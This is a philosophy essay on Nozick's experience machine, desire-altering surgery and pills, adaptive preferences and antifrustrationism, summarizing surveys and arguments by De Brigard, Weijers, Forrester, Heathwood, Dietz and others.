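| De Brigard | You are already inside and are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% of 24 |
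| Weijers | A stranger has lived half in and half out, and enjoyed the machine far more | 55% of 77 |
| Cosker-Rowland | The same stranger, but both lives will be equally happy | 10% of 81 |

De Brigard asked American undergraduates to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine, and asked whether they would unplug. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of the students should have chosen to leave. Only about half did, even when the real world offered them a fortune in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still appeals to this bias toward the familiar, along with risk aversion.

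Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. They could swap at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did. People tend to weigh losing something they have about twice as heavily as gaining something equivalent. The familiar life is outside the machine in Nozick's story but inside it in De Brigard's, and people are more likely to choose the machine when it is the life they already have.

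De Brigard's participants may not have been irrational, though, since anyone who unplugs loses every friend and relative they remember. Basil Smith (2011) criticised the experiments for this imbalance and for their small samples. He ran a similar test on a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's closest version. The reluctance to leave is therefore not peculiar to students, but it could be either a bias or an attachment. The Monaco result doesn't help hedonists much either, because people who turn down a millionaire's life to keep a familiar one don't seem to be choosing by pleasure alone.

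Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. His participants, first-year marketing and philosophy students, read about a stranger called Boris who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other permanently, and he will forget the choice. Weijers asked which option would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and everyone else.

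A small majority chose the machine. Weijers also tested versions between this one and Nozick's, which show roughly how much each change contributed. Tidying up Nozick's story raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life split between machine and reality added another 12. Weijers concluded that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

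The students' explanations give another reason for caution about the original story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as a worry that it might break down. Philosophers don't seem to be much better at imagining the offer as stated. In a study by Guido Löhr (2018), 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to do so, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople.

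Cosker-Rowland objects that Weijers's scenario isn't a fair test of hedonism, because Boris's life in the machine is so much more fun. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris but that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results support this objection, since many more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Cosker-Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that half of Boris's best experiences had happened in each place, the machine would never malfunction, and his life would be equally long and happy whichever he picked. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

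The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. Cosker-Rowland replies that people who thought so would have split about evenly between the two available answers. If so, at most about sixteen people were indifferent, since only eight chose the machine. Only one of the 73 said in a written explanation that the choice made no difference.

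The defence assumes that indifferent people choose at random, but they may not. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters still has a reason to pick reality when doing so means no loss of pleasure, since reality might matter too. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, raise this difficulty for the philosopher Eden Lin's comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same, and it applies to Boris as well. Cosker-Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

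The experiments suggest that most people value both pleasure and reality and will trade one for the other. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly argues that people who respond to the machine are weighing gains and losses rather than reporting direct intuitions about what is valuable. When Hindriks and Douven offered the pleasant experiences in a pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is less frightening than a tank, but it also leaves people able to see what is going on around them. It resembles the drug that relieves Marta while she knows that her brother is ill, whereas the machine also deceives its user. People seem to mind the deception more than the artificial pleasure, although the two offers differ in too many ways to be sure.

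### Whether happiness explains the refusal

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein 2000) defends hedonism while accepting that we want more than happiness. It objects to what Nozick infers from this. To say that something "matters" can mean that we care about it or that it makes our lives go better. Nozick's case shows that we care about reality, but he needs a further argument to show that reality makes our lives go better.

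Silverstein supports the distinction with an imaginary world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that almost everyone wants to smoke for the sake of smoking. Smoking gives them no pleasure and makes them neglect everything else, yet they refuse a cure when offered one. Their desire is strong, nearly universal and regularly satisfied, but it is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well. The smokers resemble a rat whose electrode makes it want something without liking it, and they are a problem for simple desire satisfactionism whatever we think of hedonism.

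He then explains where the desire for reality comes from. When acting on a desire makes us happy, the desire gets stronger, and in time we may want its object for its own sake. Someone who took up philosophy because it was fun may carry on for a while after the fun has gone. Silverstein adds what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Experience therefore teaches us to care about friendship, freedom and truth more than about happiness itself. (Roger Crisp gives a similar explanation in terms of evolution.)

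On this account, we dislike being cut off from reality because deception nearly always ends in misery. That dislike serves us well except in Nozick's story, which stipulates that the deception will be pleasant forever. Our refusal to enter the machine comes from a good habit that doesn't suit this case, so it is poor evidence against hedonism. Silverstein goes further and argues that hedonism best explains why all our desires lead back to happiness.

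That last step is weak. If happiness reinforces desires, that already explains why our desires lead back to happiness, whether or not hedonism is true. How a desire arose also doesn't settle what is valuable. Marta may love her brother partly because he made her childhood happy, but it doesn't follow that his recovery is worth having only for the happiness it brings.

The more modest claim, that our refusal to plug in is poor evidence, is harder to answer. Bramble asks Silverstein to explain how a person's own desire for reality leads them to judge that reality is good for people in general. Bramble himself finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone, yet he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. He also asks which of our judgements about well-being would survive Silverstein's argument. Hedonists rely on the judgement that happiness is good,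 which has a history too. Silverstein needs a reason to trust that judgement but not the one about reality, and Bramble finds his case for this underdeveloped.

### Refusing the machine without making a mistake

A simpler defense of the machine is that those who refuse it don't know what they are missing. In a 2010 online discussion, Wei Dai suggested that we might refuse only because we don't know how wireheading feels, and that a friendly AI could tell us so. Kaj Sotala replied in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* that this confuses liking something with wanting it. Someone wireheaded by a surgeon could enjoy every minute and still want it to stop.

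If wireheaded people want to stay as they are, that doesn't prove anything either. Sotala imagines "anti-wireheading", an operation that puts people in terrible pain and also makes them fight to stay in it. Afterwards they would insist on keeping the pain, but few of us would conclude that they had been wrong to refuse the operation. It changed what they wanted, and the right technology could make anyone want anything.

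Commenters pointed out that this seems to rule out ordinary mistakes. A person who refuses sushi, then tries it and loves it, will naturally say they were wrong. One reply was that this person had expected to dislike the taste and learned otherwise, whereas someone who turns down wireheading already expects, correctly, to enjoy it enormously and so has no such fact to learn. Nozick's story makes this especially clear because you know from the start that the experiences will be wonderful.

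Wei Dai answered with an example about ice cream. Suppose you choose a red ice cream over a blue one because you like red, and an AI tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Surely you would switch. Sotala agreed, because you wanted the nicer ice cream all along. But if you wanted the nicest ice cream that wasn't blue, the AI's information would make no difference. The same is true of people who want the best life they can have outside the machine. Sotala granted that some of them might change their minds if they learned how good the machine would feel.

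The title of Sotala's post is too strong, because people can be wrong about what they want. For instance, they may think they care about reality when they are only afraid of needles. Some of the students who refused Nozick's machine may have made this mistake. But the post's argument does show that a person can know exactly how pleasant the machine would be and still refuse it without being mistaken about their own desires.

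Silverstein could accept all of this, because his claim is about what is good for us, and he already grants that we want something else. The remaining disagreement is practical. If he is right, a system built to make our lives go as well as possible would have a reason to put us in the tank over our objections, while one built to satisfy our current desires would leave most of us outside.

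## The desire machine: replacing desires so that the world already meets them

In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines minor neurosurgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. You go on living in the real world and enjoy all of it, because nothing frustrates you. You also lose any motive to change things, and sink into lethargy. People who refuse Nozick's tank because they want to stay in contact with reality couldn't object to this surgery for the same reason.

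An operation that made Marta want her sick brother to be exactly as he is would replace one of her desires with one that the world already meets. Forrester's machine replaces all desires in this way.

### Why the simple theory recommends the surgery

Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) gives a version of the simple count used for Marta, which adds the strength of each satisfied desire and subtracts the strength of each frustrated one. It counts basic desires only, which are desires for things you want for their own sake. If you want to turn on the CD player just so you can hear the Pixies, the desire to hear the Pixies is the one that counts. Satisfying a desire also counts only if you still want the thing when you get it.

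Suppose Nadia has ten basic desires, each with a strength of 1. Six are satisfied and four are not, so her score is 6 − 4 = +2. The surgery replaces all ten with desires that the world already satisfies, and her score rises to +10. Her four unsatisfied desires stop counting against her because she no longer has them. On this theory, she should have the surgery.

Forrester presents the surgery as the reverse of Nozick's experience machine, because it changes your desires to fit the world instead of simulating a world to fit your desires. Hedonism recommends both, while desire satisfactionism recommends only the surgery. But Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the experience machine is a serious problem for hedonists, it is one for desire satisfactionists too. Tom, who mostly wants the experience of exploring, is a problem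 for both theories.

Forrester thinks the surgery would clearly be bad for you, and arguably worse than the tank. We pity people who have had the surgery for what they have become, rather than for their circumstances as we do with people in the tank. Some of that pity may be a reaction to their lethargy, so a fairer test would leave the patients as busy as before. They would still be glad about every famine and wrongful conviction they read about, and few parents would choose that for a child.

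### Old desires and new ones

If changes of desire can be reasonable or unreasonable, as changes of belief can, we need some standard for judging them. Forrester considers two possible standards, the desires you have before the change and those you have after it.

People normally base decisions on their present desires, so the desires Nadia has before the surgery seem the natural standard. But when you stop wanting something, it becomes less likely to happen, because you usually stop working toward it. Suppose that after the surgery Nadia abandons her old projects, and only four of the ten things she used to want come true.

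| Nadia's life | Desires used as the standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the surgery | Old | 6 − 4 = +2 |
| With the surgery | Old | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| With the surgery | New | +10 |

She should refuse if she judges by her old desires, and an artificial agent that judges by its present goals has the same reason not to rewrite them. But this standard also counts against growing up. A child who wants to be an astronaut will probably become an adult who doesn't, and who therefore never tries. According to Forrester, the standard would make almost every change of desire a mistake, and we should never have given up what we wanted as children. That is slightly too strong, since many children also want to grow up and find out what adults like. Still, it is hard to believe that adults' desires are reasonable only if they would have approved of them at age five.

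Judging by the new desires avoids this, but the verdict then depends on which new desire the person acquires. Someone who came to want to go to Mars would prefer Mars, and someone who came to want to take up woodworking would prefer woodworking. An obvious way to break the tie is to choose the desire that is easier to satisfy, which is woodworking. But if easier is better, the best desire is one the world already satisfies, so choosing desires this way leads to the desire machine.

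As with the operation on Marta, whether the surgery is wireheading depends on whether we judge it by Nadia's old desires or her new ones. It is a clear case by her old desires, since her score rose while she got less of what she wanted, but her new desires are fully met.

### Making desires coherent

Desire satisfactionists could try to block the surgery by requiring only that changes make a person's desires more coherent, without claiming that some things are more worth wanting than others. For example, a person's desires are incoherent if she wants both a thing and its opposite, wants something she knows is impossible, has desires she wants to be rid of, or doesn't want the means to her ends. Nadia's new desires may fit together perfectly, but they don't develop out of her old ones by small steps, so she would have no reason to acquire them.

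One of Forrester's three objections is that coherence works for beliefs because observation keeps supplying new information, and desires seem to have no equivalent. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has suggested using people's judgements of how good a life is, based on living it. But Nadia would judge her life after the surgery to be excellent, and in any case each person has lived only one life.

People may have more grounds for revising their desires than this allows. Uku Tooming's *Desire's Own Reasons* distinguishes getting what you want from feeling satisfied by it. If the ice cream you wanted keeps disappointing you, you will probably stop wanting it. People can also test a desire by imagining its object. In studies of food cravings, imagining the food strengthened or weakened the craving depending on how appealing the imagined scene was. Tooming concludes that a desire is correct if getting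 its object would make the person feel satisfied. This gives desires a standard of correctness without assuming that anything is good independently of us.

This standard would count against surgery that changed Nadia's wants but left her disappointed when she got what she wanted. It doesn't count against the surgery in Forrester's version, in which her experiences are all positive. That surgery has changed what satisfies her as well as what she wants, so her new desires meet the standard.

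Forrester also objects that coherence is a poor guide to ordinary changes in desire. His present desires are not a more coherent version of those he had at five, and he doesn't think he went wrong. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. People with no desires have no conflicting desires, yet it would be better for them to want something. And Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

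The remaining objection is the most damaging, because it applies however we define coherence. A rule about changing desires can forbid Nadia's surgery, but it doesn't lower her score afterwards. Desire satisfactionists would have to tell her that the surgery would make her better off but that, purely for her own sake, she shouldn't have it. Subjectivists think a person's good depends only on that person's own attitudes, so it's unclear what reason they could give for this advice.

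### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's own solution treats desire like fear or admiration. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. He thinks desires represent their objects as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to your well-being.

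Suppose Nadia's original desires have a fittingness of 0.9 on average and the ones the surgery gives her have a fittingness of 0.3. Before the surgery, her six satisfied desires are worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Afterwards, her ten are worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, so she is worse off even though she has more satisfied desires.

Following Forrester, this sum counts only satisfied desires. If frustrated desires count against her with the same weighting, her score before the surgery is 5.4 − 3.6 = 1.8, and the surgery leaves her better off after all. She would then be better off without it only if her new desires had an average fittingness below 0.18.

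The number of desires is a problem too. Someone who wants everything that happens has far more than ten desires, and many of them are fitting. Strangers recover from illnesses every day, and it is fitting to want them to. Even at an average of 0.1 each, a hundred satisfied desires would be worth 10. Forrester therefore needs either to give most of the new desires a weight of zero or less, or to limit which of them affect Nadia's well-being. He thinks that wanting injustice could never benefit her and that desires for stasis and complacency are unfitting, but neither view excludes her desires for strangers to recover.

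He might deal with them by appealing to his view that what is desirable can differ between individuals. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. Perhaps a distant stranger's recovery is less desirable *for Nadia* than her own projects are. This also makes the theory less demanding than it first appears, since it doesn't require a single list of good things for everyone. It still means giving up pure subjectivism, because whether Nadia's desires are fitting now depends on something besides those desires. Forrester thinks the theory's benefits justify giving it up. But applying the theory requires a way to find out what is fitting for a given person, and he provides only examples.

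### Accepting that the surgery might be good for you

A subjectivist can instead deny that any desire is less beneficial to satisfy just because of what it is for. In one of Heathwood's examples, twin brothers are in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the Muzak from the loudspeaker and the other listening to Mozart on headphones. If they want and enjoy their music equally, Heathwood sees no reason to think that the Muzak lover is worse off, even if Mozart is better music. He similarly defends a man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. The man's life lacks excellence, but we would harm him by making him stop.

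Heathwood explains our discomfort by pointing out that we care about more than well-being. We also rank lives by achievement, dignity and virtue, and we want the people we love to do well on those scales. He could therefore say that Nadia is well off after the surgery but that her life is still a pity. This explains why we wouldn't wish her life on anyone, but it doesn't satisfy people who think the surgery harmed *her*.

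Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, defends the general principle that, as far as self-interest goes, changing your desires to match the world is just as good as changing the world to match your desires. Dorsey disagrees. His main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which she would pass, or swallow a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks the pill would be imprudent. In his view, a fact can't count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the person performed that act. Being a pilot would be good for Faith only if she took the pill, so it gives her no reason to take it.

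Heathwood replies by replacing the pill with something more ordinary. Suppose that if Faith thought about the decision a little longer, being a pilot would come to appeal to her more, though she would learn no new facts. The structure is the same, but it no longer seems imprudent for her to keep thinking. He then removes other features that might bias us, such as how long she has wanted to be an astronaut and the impression that astronauts achieve more. In the resulting case, a man called Riesen must paint his house white or grey. He prefers white now, would come to prefer grey if he kept thinking, and will be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't seem to matter which he does.

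Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed and doesn't care about the weather, now or in the future. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. Clearly he should take the drug that makes him like the cold, even though the reason for taking it depends on a preference the drug would create.

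So it can be sensible to choose a desire because the world will satisfy it. But Steven has no existing preference for the drug to override, and Riesen's is about paint. Neither case shows that replacing something a person cares about deeply would be just as good.

Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, tries to explain this difference without giving up the desire theory. Readers naturally assume that Faith wants other things too. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life. The pill would frustrate these hidden desires. If her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and one hidden desire has a strength of 3, becoming an astronaut is worth 5 + 3 = 8. The pill gives her an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which is satisfied, but it frustrates the hidden desire, so taking it is worth 5 − 3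 = 2.

The pill could also create a desire to have changed her mind artificially. If this desire has a strength of 3, the pill is worth 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, and Faith should still refuse it. If it has a strength of 6, the two options tie at 8. Yu accepts this result, and suggests that Faith might still have reasons of self-respect to refuse. But if the strength is 9, taking the pill is worth 11 and refusing it is worth only 8. The desire machine can make Nadia want her own surgery as strongly as its designer likes, so hidden desires protect her only if the designer limits the strength of that new desire.

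### Attachments that nothing can replace

The political philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace his tastes. In his example, he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay by Michael St. Jules, changes the example so that he would spend his days happily reading about science. With this change, contempt for television can no longer explain why we object to the pill.

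John Rawls objected in 1982 that theories that favour such a pill treat us as "bare persons", ready to abandon any loyalty or conviction for a life with more overall satisfaction. The objection is partly about what it is to be attached to someone. If Arneson would leave Sam for anything that raised his score, it's doubtful that he loves Sam in the way he thinks he does. (Brian Barry replied on behalf of utilitarians that wanting to satisfy people's preferences doesn't commit anyone to creating satisfied ones.)

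St. Jules thinks Arneson can reasonably take the pill if he cares more about his own well-being than about his particular attachments. But if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however satisfied he would be afterwards.

People are sometimes wrong about what is best for them. They may not know what will happen, give too little weight to how they will feel later, or ignore some of their own emotions. In each case they neglect attitudes that they have or will have. Arneson doesn't do this if he refuses the pill, because the attitudes that favour it will then never exist. He wouldn't want to go back after taking it, but if somebody gave him a second pill that restored his old desires, he could decide that the first had been a mistake.

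A common reply is that we can oppose forcing the pill on him while admitting that it would benefit him, because people have a right not to be manipulated. St. Jules asks what such a right is for if the manipulation is better for the person. Another reply is that we can't compare lives with such different desires. On that view we don't have to recommend the pill, but we also have no reason to prevent anyone from taking it. Arneson pointed out that we would then have no reason to be glad or sorry for a friend who swallowed the pill by accident.

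St. Jules proposes that the frustration of Arneson's existing attitudes should count against the pill, and that satisfying his new attitudes, however fully, should not make up for it. If new desires can make up for the loss of old ones, it is hard to see why creating happier people couldn't make up for killing the existing ones. St. Jules also expects that it will become possible to reprogram conscious artificial minds, which would make Arneson's pill a practical question.

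Steven's case is a problem for this proposal, because if we ignored every desire that depends on our choice, we would have no reason to give him the drug that makes him like the cold. But St. Jules rejects that simple rule, and a more careful one can treat new desires differently depending on whether they are satisfied. The warm-weather drug would give Steven a desire that Fargo would frustrate for the rest of his life, which is bad for him. The cold-weather drug would give him a satisfied desire, which is neither good nor bad in itself. He should therefore take the cold-weather drug, while Arneson can still refuse his pill. This answer works only if a new satisfied desire adds nothing to a person's well-being, which Heathwood would deny.

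### Sour grapes and Stoic advice

Even without surgery, people can stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. Philosophers call desires fitted to circumstances in this way adaptive preferences, and the political theorist Jon Elster made them a standard problem for utilitarians in his essay *Sour grapes* (1982). He asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should decide what is just if their lack of options has already shaped those wants. The fox dislikes the grapes only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor reason for keeping them from him, but a utilitarian who consulted him would find no harm in doing so.

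The fox in the fable has a false belief, since the grapes may be sweet, so his adjustment resembles the forged letter that reassures Marta. A fox who knew the grapes were sweet and lost interest in them would not be making a mistake, and would resemble Nadia instead. Elster also distinguished adapting without noticing from deliberately trying to shape one's own desires, which he called character planning.

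Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry instead that adaptive preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good for them and hold back progress in developing countries. A woman who has never had the chance to go to school may say that she doesn't want an education. If we count only satisfied desires, she has lost nothing. Forrester's theory gives some grounds for saying that she has lost something, because an education may be desirable for her even if she has learned not to want one. Asking what she wanted before she adapted may not help, since she may never have wanted anything else.

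Yet adapting can be good for people. Yu gives the example of a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't change his height, so he would be much better off if he came to want the height he has. Yu also describes a person with no musical talent who wants to be a violinist but would flourish as an engineer. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify them by asking how the person appraises them.

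This test works well for the man who wanted to be taller, who can think about his old desire and be glad to have lost it. It works less well for the woman without schooling, because her appraisal may have adapted along with her preference. It fails completely for Nadia, because she now wants everything to be as it is, including her own desires. Her appraisal would be informative only if she had made it before the surgery.

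The oldest defence of adapting comes from the Stoics. Epictetus advised his students not to ask that things happen as they want, but to want them to happen as they do. That almost describes Forrester's machine. But students who took this advice already wanted to have such desires, so the change was not a mistake by the standard of their old desires. They also worked towards it through argument and practice, and could stop if they came to think it was wrong.

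Stoic acceptance doesn't require lethargy either. Epictetus quotes an earlier Stoic, Chrysippus, who said that as long as he didn't know what was coming, he would choose things that suit human nature, such as health. But if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would want to be ill. Following his example, Marta would look for a treatment while there might be one, and try to accept her brother's illness only once she knew that nothing could be done. Many people would think that even this asks too much, because grief seems a fitting response to losing a brother. But the Stoics did not apply this advice to their own conduct. A Stoic who had been cruel was supposed to do better next time, whereas Nadia would be as pleased with her own cruelty as with everything else.

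## The pill and the red tree: whether a new, already satisfied desire benefits anyone

Suppose someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. She now has a new desire that is already satisfied. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that this does Kate no favour. He thinks that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference.

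Forrester's surgery and Faith's pill both had a drawback, because people's old desires went unmet. Kate's case has no such drawback, since she still wants everything she wanted before and her chances of getting it haven't changed. Her case therefore isolates the question of whether satisfied desires are goods that we have reason to produce. If they are, a very easy way to help people would be to make them want things that have already happened.

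Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a similar case in 1984, and *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) discusses it at length. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will give you a lifetime's supply. The desire, the injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire would become extremely painful if you left it unmet for an hour. The rest of your life goes on as before. Over thirty years, the drug would give you almost 11,000 strong, satisfied desires. If your well-being is the sum of your satisfied desires, Parfit has done you an enormous favour, which he thought implausible.

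Readers may dislike the drug because they imagine the supply running out. The tree carries no such risk, but it matters so little that a small benefit to Kate would be easy to overlook. The two cases have different weaknesses, so they are more persuasive together than alone.

### The proactive and reactive views

While defending utilitarians against Rawls's complaint about "bare persons" in 1989, Brian Barry adapted Jan Narveson's slogan about population, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In Barry's version, someone who values desire satisfaction could favour satisfying people's desires while being neutral about creating satisfied desires. He thought this was the more plausible way to understand the value of getting what we want.

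The philosopher Alexander Dietz has developed Barry's distinction into a contrast between two views of well-being. On the proactive view, acquiring a new satisfied desire benefits you in itself. On the reactive view, you benefit only from the satisfaction of desires you already have. (Both views allow for indirect benefits, as when a new taste for running improves someone's health.)

The proactive view fits some everyday judgements. We seem to do friends a favour when we introduce them to a hobby or a dish that they come to love, and people who care about hardly anything seem to miss out on something. The view also explains why death is bad for people without plans. A newborn baby has no desires about its adult life, and a carefree teenager or someone with a broken heart may have few about the distant future. On the reactive view, it is hard to say what they would lose by dying, because most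 of the desires a long life would satisfy don't exist yet. Symmetry also supports the proactive view, since giving someone a desire that will be frustrated seems to harm them, and it would be odd if giving them one that will be satisfied did nothing for them.

The hobby example is weaker evidence than it looks that a new, satisfied desire benefits someone. A friend who takes up the cello also gets pleasure, skill and company from it, so a hedonist could explain the benefit without mentioning desire. The examples of Kate's tree and Parfit's drug lack most of these other goods, and the new desire seems to benefit the person much less.

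One argument for the reactive view appeals to direction of fit. If the world is supposed to match our desires, then choosing desires because the world already matches them looks like cheating, as it was for Anscombe's shopper to cross out "butter". The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a woman has to suit her as she is. Hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination could make her care about all sorts of things, but that would alter her to fit the supposed good.

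Many people adopt a desire theory because they think a person's good depends on what that person cares about. But on the proactive view, having more satisfied desires is good even for someone who doesn't want more, just as hedonists hold that pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it. Kate may never have cared how many satisfied desires she had.

The sceptic who says that satisfying desires and altering them are equivalent must assume the proactive view. If the reactive view is right, Marta benefits when her brother is cured, but not when she is given a new desire that is already satisfied.

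### Desires without appeal

Heathwood accepts the proactive view but denies that it commits him to recommending Parfit's drug. He thinks a desire affects a person's well-being only if its object appeals to them, so being disposed to try to get it is not enough. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. If he does this without interest or enthusiasm, turning on radios does him no good. Parfit's addict, as Parfit describes him, seems to be in a similar state.

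Suppose instead that the drug appeals to the addict every morning and he likes how it makes him feel. In that case, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits him. The addict doesn't get ill, need larger doses or worry about running out, so his "addiction" lacks most of what makes addiction bad. Heathwood compares the case to discovering a new food that is easy to get.

Parfit's solution was to count people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them, instead of adding up their daily desires. Someone who would rather not be an addict might then gain nothing from the drug. But Heathwood describes a case in which you divert a runaway trolley from five strangers onto yourself because, on reflection, you prefer that outcome. The choice is heroic, but surely not the best one for you. Adding up future desires explains why, since dying deprives you of all the satisfactions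 you would have had, but it also counts in favour of the drug.

A case from the philosopher Fred Feldman is closer to Kate's. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so acquires a desire not to be eaten by one. That desire is already satisfied, but she seems no better off than if she had never thought about it. Heathwood's explanation is that Lois would choose almost anything over being eaten, but can't feel strongly about something she knows won't happen.

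Whether this helps with Kate depends on what the pill does. If it only disposes her to choose red when someone asks, Heathwood can say that she gains nothing. If the thought of the red tree delights her, his theory implies that she benefits. But he also holds that pleasure is wanting something and believing that it is so. If Kate wants the tree to be red in the relevant sense, and knows that it is, she must therefore be pleased. That makes it hard to tell whether people who think she benefits are responding to the satisfied desire or to the pleasure.

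Kate might also never learn what colour the tree is. Yu says that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it. If Kate's wish for a red tree has a strength of 5 and her wish to know has a strength of 4, a red tree she never hears about is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her, which is easy to mistake for nothing. Yu admits that this explanation fails when the wish to know is much weaker than the wish for a red tree.

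Yu's example of two businessmen counts against a stricter rule, that people benefit only from satisfactions they know about. Both men want love and respect and have no opinion on whether they have them, but only one does. He seems better off than the other, so ignorance alone can't explain why Kate's pill seems worthless.

### A hypnotised reader

Heathwood's restriction still allows that some new satisfied desires are beneficial. The reactive view denies this, and Dietz argues that it is hard to turn the denial into a workable theory. His example is a woman hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did not benefit her, getting the book now would. Dietz's principle is that once someone has a desire, satisfying it benefits them.

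Now suppose a bookseller knows the hypnosis is coming and has no say in whether it happens. If he orders the book today, it will arrive by the time she wants it. This seems to benefit her too, although she doesn't want the book yet. Dietz's second principle is that a bystander who knows someone will acquire a desire can benefit that person by making sure it is satisfied.

Supporters of the reactive view should find both principles attractive, because the bookseller only responds to a desire that will exist whatever he does. But if the book benefits the woman, a hypnotist who makes her want it and then gives her a copy also seems to leave her better off than before. Dietz considers six ways to avoid this result and finds a serious drawback in each.

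### Counting only frustrated desires

Fehige's theory, antifrustrationism, holds that frustrated desires are bad and satisfied ones are merely not bad. The philosopher Peter Singer compares this to a ledger, in which creating a desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Suppose Kate has ten equally strong desires before she gets the pill, six satisfied and four frustrated.

| Kate's situation | Satisfied | Frustrated | Simple balance | Antifrustrationist count |
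|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 6 | 4 | +2 | −4 |
| Pill, but the tree is still green | 6 | 5 | +1 | −5 |
| Pill, and the tree is red | 7 | 4 | +3 | −4 |

On the simple balance, the pill and the paint together raise Kate's score from +2 to +3. Under antifrustrationism, her score stays at −4. Antifrustrationism also satisfies both of Dietz's principles, because once Kate has the wish, or is certain to get it, painting the tree keeps her score from falling to −5.

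Antifrustrationism is extremely pessimistic. A life in which every desire comes true scores 0, the same as never having existed, and a single frustrated desire makes a life worse than that. Fehige accepts this. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent future suffering, and its page *Antifrustrationism* lists eight published critiques of the theory and invites researchers to answer them. Dietz adds that the theory doesn't capture the spirit of the reactive view, because it replaces an objective good, satisfied desire, with an objective evil, frustrated desire, much as a hedonist might decide that only pain matters.

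Antifrustrationism also doesn't rule out removing desires. Marta scores −10 while her brother is ill and she wants him to recover. She scores 0 if he recovers, but also if an operation makes her stop caring, unless the theory counts desires she no longer has. The theory therefore blocks the version of the sceptic's argument that relies on adding satisfied desires, because Kate gains nothing from her pill. But it strengthens the version that relies on removing unsatisfied ones, because an operation on Marta can rank as highly as a cure for her brother.

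### Excluding some desires

Other formulations count satisfied desires in a person's favour but exclude the troublesome ones. They could exclude any desire with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an advertisement. But then the hypnotised woman would gain nothing from her book, however much she wanted it. Like the proactive view, this rule also gives people a reason to acquire as many desires as possible, though only from approved sources.

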